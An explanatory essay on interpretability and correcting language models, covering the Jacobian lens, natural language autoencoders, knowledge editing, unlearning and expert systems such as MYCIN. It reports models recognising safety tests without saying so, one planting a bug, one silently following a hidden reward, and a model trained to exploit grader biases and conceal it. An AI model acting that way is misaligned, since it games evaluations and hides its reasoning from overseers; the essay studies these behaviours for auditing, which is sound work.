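The experiment shows that a model can pass a safety test partly because it recognises the test. Other factors may also have prevented blackmail, since the model still refused in most runs and usually gave ethical reasons. The size of the effect is uncertain because a direction for "fake" might help the model judge whether an action is dishonest as well as spot a test, so removing it could weaken more than one reason to refuse.

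The lens also produced "fake" in several of the other cases that Gurnee and colleagues examined. In one, the word appeared because Opus 4.5 had detected that an auditor's search results were invented, and in another because Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one. Only the surrounding transcript showed whether the model had detected a deception or was planning one.

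The blackmail test gives an example of the problem Chalmers raised with "kill" and "humans". Just before Sonnet 4.5 began its reply, the lens's word list included "leverage", "murder" and "solution". These words might reflect a plan, a danger the model had noticed, or merely the kind of story it was reading.

### Words without grammar

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". Some abstract ideas may have no recognisable words. Gurnee and colleagues propose ways to cover longer phrases.

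However, a larger vocabulary wouldn't show how the words fit together grammatically. They point out that a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects these concepts. The J-space has some of the six properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for, since its parts are discrete, fairly abstract and usable in many kinds of inference. But the lens gives no evidence that the model applies a predicate to a particular subject.

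The grammar may still be somewhere in the model. GPT-OSS distinguishes a clever doctor from a clever lawyer, and McCoy and colleagues found that this information was spread over much of the sentence. The lens reads one position at a time and scores each token separately, so it would miss such structure even if the words in the J-space were part of it. The readings are an unordered list because of how the lens works, so we can't use them to determine whether the thoughts behind them have grammar.

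Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the shared workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems, and people become conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written at Anthropic's invitation, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcome the parallel. They think the human workspace evolved a "quasi-symbolic language of thought". They note that J-space activity is "spiky", with a few directions much stronger than the rest, as one would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols.

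Spikiness is evidence of separate items, but separate items need not be joined by grammar, as a shopping list shows. Dehaene and Naccache ascribe grammar to the human workspace and suggest exploring the parallel further, without claiming to have found grammar in Claude. One difference they list is that human working memory holds three or four things, while the J-space can hold about 25 active words, although these often belong to a few related ideas. With lists of unrelated words, Gurnee and colleagues found only about six in the J-space at once, and one or two in any single layer.

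Other commentators were more doubtful about the comparison. Patrick Butlin and colleagues at the research group Eleos AI call the work highly significant, but they are uncertain about parts of the case for a global workspace and very uncertain about subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result does not show whether the model has experience. An inspector can set that question aside, because the swaps work or fail in the same way whatever the answer is.

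### Models' reports about themselves

If the J-space contains what a model is disposed to put into words, inspectors might be able to learn its contents by asking the model. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. As the model read the question, they added the direction for a concept such as "lightning" to its activations. The model named the concept in more than half of the trials, and the planted direction didn't make it say "lightning" earlier in its reply. When the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads that best carry J-space content between positions, the success rate fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads didn't cause a similar drop, so some of the model's reports do depend on the state they describe.

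A model's reports about how it reached an answer are less reliable. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of its own addition had little to do with how it actually added. That would make sense if models do arithmetic with rules of thumb that never enter the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache compare the model's mistaken account with experiments in which people confidently misdescribe the causes of their own behaviour.

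Models can also leave something out of their answers that shows up inside them. In one experiment, researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected, such as one side of a trade-off between animal welfare and cheap food. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. When the researchers made it begin with a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for somebody else, it defended that opening only 3% of the time.

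Reports of experience are even harder to interpret. Suppressing part of the J-space made Claude models describe their own experience flatly and mechanically. But they also described an imagined person opening a letter from an old friend this way, so the suppression apparently removed a general way of writing about experience rather than a special source of self-knowledge.

### Turning activations into sentences

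Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tried to get sentences out of activations instead of lists of words. Their natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it squeezes each activation through a passage of English. It uses two extra copies of the model under study, one to write descriptions and one to rebuild activations from them:

1. The researchers record an activation h while the original model reads some text.
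2. The describing copy receives h in place of a word and writes a description of it.
3. The rebuilding copy receives only the description and produces an activation ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the rebuilding copy to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ, and rewards the describing copy for descriptions that keep this distance small.

The researchers score the result as

1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to the mean activation)

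A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is perfect. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loop doesn't reward a description for being true or readable, so the two copies could, in principle, invent a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the describing copy for drifting too far from its starting point. In some early runs without the summaries, the text turned to gibberish while the score improved. The researchers tested the final descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

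The descriptions have the form Chalmers asks for. During the blackmail test, one description of an activation in Opus 4.6 read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This specifies what is constructed and for what purpose, which the word "fake" alone would not.

Researchers can also edit sentences that describe a model's activations. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random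 vector.

This is stronger evidence than a plausible sentence, because the edit changed only how the descriptions presented the reward, and the choice of number changed to match. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the effect didn't seem to occur in the public version.

### Counting silent suspicions

The researchers used the descriptions to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that. They looked at 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of their descriptions referred to an evaluation. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of suspicion in 16% of cases in a coding test for destructive actions and on 26% of problems in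 a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

The percentages are better for comparing tests than for measuring what the model believes. Counting 50 tokens instead of 10 would raise them. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, but both were about designing evaluations, so it had apparently picked up the topic of the conversation rather than a belief that the conversation was a test. In the blackmail test, it detected less suspicion than the model had openly written down. Still, the measure fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested.

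### Details that the describing model invents

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description for a two-line poem about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another, for a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, mentioned a historical source that the passage didn't name. The rate of such errors stayed roughly the same throughout training.

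Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but this difference was too unreliable to use for checking individual claims.

An inspector can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but can't use that text to check a claim that the model suspects or plans something. The rules for spotting errors come from claims about the text and might not hold for claims about the model's thinking. The initial training may also encourage invented claims about the model's thinking, because it used summaries that required Claude to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage.

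The describing copy is also a language model, so it might use what it learned in training to infer something that the activation doesn't contain, and include it in the description. The Jacobian lens is much less prone to this problem because it performs one fixed calculation, but that also prevents it from expressing a relation between concepts. The lens also takes far less compute. The describing copy writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

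### Looking for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions help in an audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on fictional documents. It had learned from them that the automatic graders used in training have 52 unusual preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the model's strange behaviour without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

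The descriptions made success several times more likely, but the audit still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular preferences but not the motive that connected them.

The successes may have another explanation. The describing copy began with the target's weights, which already contained information from the fictional documents. When it wrote about "known reward model biases", it may have drawn partly on that information and not only on the activation it was given. Its description is still a useful clue for an auditor, because the copy learned about the biases from the same training as the target, but it is weaker evidence that the target was using the idea at that moment.

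Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model with the same kind of hidden motive. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never showed them in a comparison model without the motive. This supports the claim that the idea was active, and the sentences suggest what the idea was.

The descriptions were most convincing when they led to something people could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the reply began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples of that mistake.

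## Can a system be corrected if its beliefs are not stored one by one?

Researchers traced Opus 4.6's Russian replies to badly translated training data, so they knew what to fix. A false belief in a finished model is harder to correct. Lenat and Marcus want a system to store each belief separately, so that an editor can change one without changing the rest. Three philosophers argued in 1990 that some neural networks have no separate beliefs to change.

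### Henry's car keys

Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. The story makes sense because we ordinarily think that people gain and lose beliefs one at a time. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, call this way of thinking propositional modularity, the assumption that beliefs are separate, meaningful states, each of which can affect what a person does on one occasion but not on another.

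Their example of a belief that plays no part in reaching a conclusion involves Inspector Clouseau. The butler claims he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief alone would be enough to support that conclusion, and we assume there is a fact about which one he used.

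If Clouseau turns out to be wrong about the hotel, he needs to reconsider a conclusion he based only on that belief, but not one he based only on his belief about the train. Modularity would therefore let an editor change a single belief and know exactly what depended on it.

### A seventeenth proposition

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether sixteen statements about dogs, cats and fish were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It learned to output more than 0.9 for true statements, such as "Dogs have fur", and less than 0.1 for false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They then trained Network B in the same way on those sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs".

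A semantic network, an older kind of model, gives each proposition its own node. The seventeenth proposition would be an extra node, and an editor could delete it to get the original model back. But Networks A and B differed throughout, and no part of Network B stood for the proposition that fish have eggs.

The input codes help explain this. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with 11, so the weights on the first two inputs contribute to every output. Suppose Network A wrongly classified "Fish have fleas" as true. An engineer could train it to correct this error, but any change to those weights would also affect its output for "Dogs have fleas".

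The comparison exaggerates the effect of adding one proposition. Networks usually start training from random weights, so two networks can differ throughout even if they learn the same things. A fairer test would start from Network A and look for the smallest change that adds the proposition about fish eggs.

Some critics replied that a belief could be the pattern of activity on the hidden units, which is different for each statement. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but a pattern of activity lasts only while the network processes the statement. Correcting the activity is temporary for the same reason. When researchers moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer inside GPT-OSS, they changed how it handled one sentence. The correction would have to be repeated every time or made in the weights.

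Ramsey and colleagues admitted that a network might store propositions separately in some hidden code. They said that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they left that task to their critics.

### Changing the capital of France

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues seemed to have found something like individually stored facts in GPT models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the subject, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations a few at a time. Restoring those in the middle layers at the last token of the subject often brought the answer back.

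They concluded that the neurons in these layers work like a lookup table. A pattern for the subject, the key, goes in, and the weights turn it into a pattern that contains facts about the subject, the value. To make a model say that the capital of France is Lyon, their method takes three steps:

1. Record the key k that the layer receives for "France".
2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Lyon".
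3. Change the weights W so that k now produces v, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The new weights are

W + (v − Wk) ⊗ u

The bracket is the difference between the new value and the old one. The vector u, scaled so that u · k = 1, determines which other keys the change affects.

Suppose the key for France is (1, 0) and the key for Italy is (0.6, 0.8). The value for Paris is (4, 0), for Rome (0, 4) and for Lyon (3, 2). To change the value for France from Paris to Lyon, the edit has to add (−1, 2).

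| Choice of u | Weights | Value for France | Value for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | [4 −3 / 0 5] | (4, 0), Paris | (0, 4), Rome |
| (1, 0) | [3 −3 / 2 5] | (3, 2), Lyon | (−0.6, 5.2), no longer Rome |
| (1, −0.75) | [3 −2.25 / 2 3.5] | (3, 2), Lyon | (0, 4), Rome |

Using the key for France as u also changes the layer's output for Italy, because the two keys overlap. Meng's method instead sets u to a rescaled C⁻¹k, where C summarises the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text. With only these two keys, the formula gives u = (1, −0.75), which leaves the output for Italy unchanged.

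The problem returns if we add a third country, Spain, with key (0.8, 0.6). The same edit shifts Spain's value by 0.35 × (−1, 2), and no choice of u protects both Italy and Spain. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but it must handle far more subjects than it has dimensions.

On its own tests, the method almost always made the new answer more likely than the old one, and it did so for about 96% of reworded prompts.

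### When the consequences don't follow

Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their edits worked in only one direction. A model edited to complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" may not complete "Lyon is the capital of" with "France".

In 2023 two groups tested the consequences of edits more broadly. Roi Cohen and colleagues checked, for example, whether a model that had learned of a person's new father also changed its answers about that person's siblings. Editing methods often failed these tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues asked questions that used an edited fact as a middle step. For example, if Britain has a new prime minister, the prime minister's spouse is probably a different person too. After edits with Meng's method, GPT-J usually gave the new fact when asked directly, but it answered fewer than one in five of the multi-step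 questions correctly.

Also in 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues undermined the reason for editing the middle layers. They compared the layers where tracing located each fact with the layers where editing it worked best, and found almost no relation, so locating a fact inside a model doesn't show where to change it. The two places can differ because an edit can override information at a different point from where the model normally retrieves it.

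By 2025, direct edits also looked doubtful. Wanli Yang and colleagues found that editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. One reason for the gap was that researchers in the earlier tests had given the model the correct beginning of each answer. The methods also broke down after about a thousand consecutive edits, which is a small number for a model that people want to keep up to date.

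A model's failure to draw the consequences of a belief doesn't prove that it lacks separate beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues point out that someone can believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still keep looking for them in the bedroom. Separate storage makes this mistake easier, because if one belief can change while all the others stay the same, something else has to update the ones that depended on it.

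More recent work suggests that facts in language models are spread out, but much less than in Network B. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), for 15 of 18 facts, Shone and Dunlap had to remove between 44 and 273 of a model's about 460,000 neurons to make it get the fact wrong.

An editor can find the neurons for a fact, but they aren't reserved for it, as the neuron shared by John the Ripper and the Gospel of John shows. An editor who deletes a belief may also get a new false one that sounds just as plausible. When the researchers interfered with the neurons for who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez.

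### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

Sometimes people want to remove a whole subject from a model, such as how to attack computer networks. Researchers call this unlearning. *K-Bench* (2026) divides the methods into those that change the model's weights and those that leave the weights alone and alter the input, the activations or the output while the model runs. Methods of the second kind can preserve general ability, but the model may still contain the knowledge. Changing the weights ought to remove it more thoroughly.

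Shone and Dunlap tested 23 publicly available models whose weights other researchers had changed to remove knowledge of hacking, and concluded that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead. Some of the models scored close to 25% on the usual test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before their weights were changed.

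The knowledge was hidden in two main ways:

- In some models, text about hacking acts as a trigger that disrupts the rest of the computation. The methods that looked best on the multiple-choice test were of this kind.
- In others, the right answer seems to form about halfway through the network and then gets suppressed near the end. The training had made neurons that are active for all kinds of text between 3 and 50 times stronger, and in one method hundreds of times.

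Both kinds of hiding were easy to undo. In several models, resetting a few dozen neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. For two of the methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Neither intervention gave the models new information, so the knowledge must have been there already. However, ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is much easier than carrying out an attack.

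Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without examining models' internals. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on different facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on the second set recovered to 88% of its original level. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a Microsoft study that recovered supposedly forgotten facts by rewording questions and using strategic prompts. The highest recovery rate across its tests was 84.3%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

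Even when a model has really lost a fact, it may easily work it out again. Suppose a model forgets which city Ann lives in but still knows that she lives beside the Spanish Steps and that the Steps are in Rome. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes mapping the facts from which a model could reconstruct the target, then finding the set of links that breaks every route and whose removal does the least damage. In this case, the method should remove the fact about Ann's neighbourhood and keep the one about the Spanish Steps, which many other people need. The paper reports much deeper forgetting than with methods that treat each fact on its own.

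Designers can also build a model so that a subject can be removed later. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn to store knowledge from particular sources in separate parts, called sinks. With the sink for the Harry Potter books switched on, one model continued a sentence about Mr and Mrs Dursley by mentioning Hogwarts and Dudley, but with the sink off it wrote about a city council. On tests of how well it knew the books, the model with the sink off matched a model retrained without them.

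This is good evidence that separate storage makes removal more reliable, and the contents of a sink don't have to be readable. But turning off a sink that holds seven novels removes all of them, so it can't correct a single mistake about Hogwarts. Anthropic has developed a related method, GRAM, for knowledge that can be used for good or harm, but has not tried it on its largest models. It warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

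### Training what a model would say

Engineers usually correct a model's behaviour by training it further, without looking for a belief to edit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an unusual version of this, which trains a model on something it would say only if interrupted. The idea came from experiments with the Jacobian lens, which suggested that models reason silently with the same representations they use for words. If so, changing what a model would say about a situation should also change how it thinks in that situation, even when nobody asks.

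The researchers call the technique counterfactual reflection training. It works like this:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 starts work on ten thousand tasks, and the researchers stop each one at a random point. In some it has already done something wrong, in some it might be about to, and others are ordinary.
2. They add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model writes a reflection of two to four paragraphs. To help it, the researchers show it twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
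4. They delete the principles and train the model to produce the reflection without them. They don't train it on the actions in the task.

After this training, the model behaved measurably better on tasks that nobody interrupted. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens while it worked. When the researchers removed these representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

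That last step makes the result more convincing because it shows that the better behaviour depended on the concepts the training had added. It also shows that people can correct a model's conduct without knowing which weights were responsible. But the method gives a model a general concern for honesty and can't target one particular false belief. It also might not change a habit that never involves these representations.

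Anyone who corrects a model by training also has to find out what else the training changed. Shone and Dunlap tested this with 68 models. Further training had given 58 of them a hidden behaviour, such as a false fact or a habit that appears only under certain conditions, and the other ten were clean controls. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each model without knowing what its training had taught it. 凤凰网 reports that on the 58 models with hidden behaviours, the auditor was right 40% of the time when it could only look at outputs, 61% when it could also push a model along the main directions in which training had changed it, and 75% when it had information about individual neurons as well.

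### Three sentences that can't all be true

So far the comparison has favoured separate sentences. But suppose that a database contains these three:

1. Every government sits in its country's capital.
2. Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands.
3. The Dutch government does not sit in Amsterdam.

Any two of the three sentences can be true together, but all three can't. An editor can read each sentence and delete any of them in a second, and deleting any one removes the contradiction. She can infer by logic that at least one sentence is false, but not which one. The first is false because the Dutch government sits in The Hague, but she has to know something about the Netherlands to know that.

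A truth maintenance system, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, helps with the bookkeeping. It records the reasons for every belief. Suppose a travel program has used sentences 1 and 2 to conclude that the Dutch government sits in Amsterdam, and has then concluded that a diplomat needs a hotel there. When sentence 3 arrives, the system does the following:

1. It follows the recorded reasons back from the contradiction and finds that sentences 1, 2 and 3 are jointly responsible.
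2. It notes that these three must never be accepted together again.
3. It withdraws one of them, say sentence 1.
4. It withdraws every conclusion that has lost its support. The hotel booking goes too, unless the program has another reason for it, such as a conference in Amsterdam.

Clouseau needed this when he was wrong about the hotel, and the edited language models lacked it. But the third step is still a guess. If the system withdraws sentence 2 instead, it will carry out the rest of the procedure in the same way and end up believing that Amsterdam is not the capital. Johan de Kleer's 1986 design avoids guessing too early by tracking all the consistent combinations of sentences at once. In this example it would track three, each with two of the sentences, and somebody would still have to choose one before booking the hotel.

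In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson asked what any reasonable change of belief must look like. Their theory of belief revision starts with a set of beliefs K and a new belief p. To accept p, first remove enough from K that it no longer implies the opposite of p, and then add p:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The result has to include p. It must be consistent, unless p contradicts itself. If p didn't conflict with anything in K, the result should keep everything in K.

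Let K contain sentences 1 and 2, and let p be sentence 3. Giving up either sentence 1 or sentence 2 satisfies these rules. To decide between them, the theory needs a ranking of how reluctant the believer is to give up each belief, which Gärdenfors and Makinson call entrenchment. If particular facts rank above general rules, the believer gives up sentence 1, which is correct.

The theory doesn't provide the ranking, and no simple ranking will always work. Someone who reads that a neighbour is 210 years old should keep the general rule about how long people live and reject the report. The basic form of the theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that the new belief is right.

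### What an editor gains from separate sentences

An explicit store with recorded reasons would solve several of the problems with language models. An editor who changes the recorded capital of France can be sure that the entry for Italy has not changed. She can list the conclusions that used the old capital, and undo her change if it was a mistake. No current method for editing a network's weights offers all of this.

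She still can't always be sure that a deleted fact is gone, since it may follow from the sentences that remain. Any large enough database will contain facts that can be worked out from others, just as the model could work out Ann's city from her neighbourhood. She can check for this in a small table, but there is no general procedure for checking in a logic as expressive as the one Lenat and Marcus want. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every set of sentences in standard predicate logic, whether another sentence follows from them.

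Recorded reasons also cover only the conclusions that the system drew from its stored sentences. Correcting the board record in Dennett's chess program would not stop it from bringing its queen out early, because no stored belief causes that behavior.

For facts that change often, engineers can avoid some of this by keeping them in ordinary text outside the network and giving the model the relevant passage with each question. Cohen and colleagues found that stating a new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. The text is as easy to correct as a row in a table, and the network can work out many consequences without anyone writing rules for them. But the old fact is still in the weights, and the model may revert to it when the passage is missing.

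## Have systems built from readable parts been easier to trust?

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built large programs called expert systems. They interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as if-then rules, each of which people could read and edit. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks with parts that people are meant to be able to read. Both kinds of system have a mixed record.

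### A rule from MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It had roughly 500 rules. Rule 009 applies to round organisms that are gram-negative, meaning they don't keep a certain dye. It assigns a certainty of 0.8 to the organism being *Neisseria*, a group that includes a common cause of meningitis.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If a second rule supports the same conclusion, its factor closes that fraction of the remaining gap to 1. For example, factors of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9.

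*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program MYCIN could show its reasoning to a doctor. Programmers had built every rule from 60 basic functions, each of which had an English template with blanks to fill in. MYCIN could therefore print any rule in English, including new ones, without anyone writing a description of it.

In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor can type WHY instead of answering. The program then prints its current goal, finding the organism's category, and the rule it is trying to apply. It also lists the conditions already established, such as that the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule supports one family of bacteria with a certainty of 0.8. Typing WHY again brings up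 the next goal, finding the organism's identity, and the rule that connects the two goals.

The doctor can also type HOW to ask where an established fact came from. For one fact, MYCIN names the rule that produced it. For another, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

This is very close to what Lenat and Marcus want from a trustworthy system, which should be able to trace any conclusion to its sources. A doctor who thought the laboratory had misread the stain could see exactly where the mistake entered the reasoning.

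### Ten cases of meningitis

In 1979 the MYCIN team published a blind test of the program's prescriptions. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes the test in detail. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

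Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the judge's own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause |
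|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. The test shows that MYCIN was about as good as a good specialist, but not that it was better, because its lead over the best of the five was only two ratings and ten cases is a small sample. Some of MYCIN's failures were matters of opinion. For one patient, it prescribed penicillin alone. Four of the eight judges prescribed the same, but the other four rejected it because they wanted a second drug as well.

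The judges saw MYCIN's prescriptions but not its rules or explanations, so an unreadable program that gave the same advice would have got the same score. The best evidence that MYCIN deserved a doctor's trust therefore came from testing its behaviour. Yu and colleagues thought that cost, legal implications and acceptance by doctors still needed study. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

### The reasons that the rules left out

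William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, tried to use its rules to teach medical students. If the rules contained what experts know, a tutoring program should have been able to teach it. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he reports that the rules contained little of the experts' understanding.

One of MYCIN's rules is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and teeth, which can permanently discolour a child's teeth, and people don't want that. MYCIN contains none of this reasoning, so it could print the rule but not justify it. The reasoning matters for treating patients as well as for teaching, because someone who knows only the rule can't tell when to break it. For example, a child with a deadly infection and no other treatment should probably get the drug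 despite the risk to their teeth.

Clancey found that much else was missing or hidden:

- Some clauses weren't medical evidence at all. One rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age clause is there so that the program doesn't ask about alcoholism in children, but it looks just like the other clause.
- The order of the clauses determined which question MYCIN pursued first. The rule's author had often chosen that order for a reason, and hadn't recorded the reason.
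- The order of the rules also affected the order of the questions, and this really was arbitrary. MYCIN tried rules in the order in which people had entered them.

A student who asked why MYCIN was considering one disease before another might therefore look for a medical reason when the order came only from how the rules were numbered. Anyone could read the rules, but no one could tell from them whether the order was a deliberate strategy or an accident.

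*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the original report of this research, argues that making the missing knowledge behind a system's rules explicit helps people to understand and modify the system. But doctors often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct, or took a long time to reconstruct a reason. Clancey also doubted that a program should diagnose by working through the full chain of causes, because many of the steps can't be checked in a patient. Experts use shortcuts because they work, so a system's best rules for solving problems may not be its best explanations.

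### XCON and Cyc

MYCIN was small enough for a few people to know most of its rules. XCON, a rule-based system originally called R1, grew larger, and its subject kept changing. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which used it from 1980 to check customers' computer orders and work out how the components should fit together. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

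XCON was also very hard to maintain. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that it had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, mainly because the company kept introducing new products. That is around 60 rules a week. Each rule was still readable, but it ran whenever its conditions matched the current state of the configuration, so a new rule could run when its author didn't expect it to, or stop an older one from running.

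Digital's engineers responded by reorganising XCON with a new method called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". It required them to state which stage of the task each rule belonged to and how the program should choose between competing rules. They had the same problem as Clancey, who needed the hidden strategy in order to teach, but they needed it to change a rule without breaking something.

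Cyc was a much larger attempt to build AI from readable knowledge. Lenat began it in 1984, and two years later he estimated that it would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history, *Obituary for Cyc*, the project took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million and reached some 30 million assertions. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn mostly by reading, with people only helping. That never happened, although Cyc found some commercial uses.

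Cyc's failure to become widely used is at most indirect evidence about trust. An editor can still find a false statement in Cyc and correct it. But people can rely on a system only for what it can do, and writing common sense by hand took too much work and covered too little of the world.

### What a name can hide

The names in even a small set of rules can mislead a reader. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott (not the McDermott behind XCON) criticised researchers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Such a name describes what the programmer hopes the part will do. McDermott suggested calling the part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

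Clancey found that in many of MYCIN's rules, the certainty factor reflected both the strength of the evidence for a disease and how important it was to consider that disease when choosing treatment. A dangerous infection could therefore get a higher number than the evidence for it justified. Readers of the English version couldn't have known this, because the program printed "strongly suggestive evidence" next to a number like 0.8, which made the number look like a measure of evidence alone.

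As a student, Clancey labelled his printout of Mycin's rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought a more accurate title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

We can apply McDermott's test to Rule 009 by replacing every name in it with a code, as with the engineer's table of capitals after she lost the key. The program would draw the same conclusions. But MYCIN also used the names to ask its questions, and a doctor who reads "gram stain" in a question finds the result of the stain. The names in the questions therefore helped give the symbols their meaning, because doctors acted on them. This doesn't apply to names used only inside the program, since no doctor has to answer a question about them.

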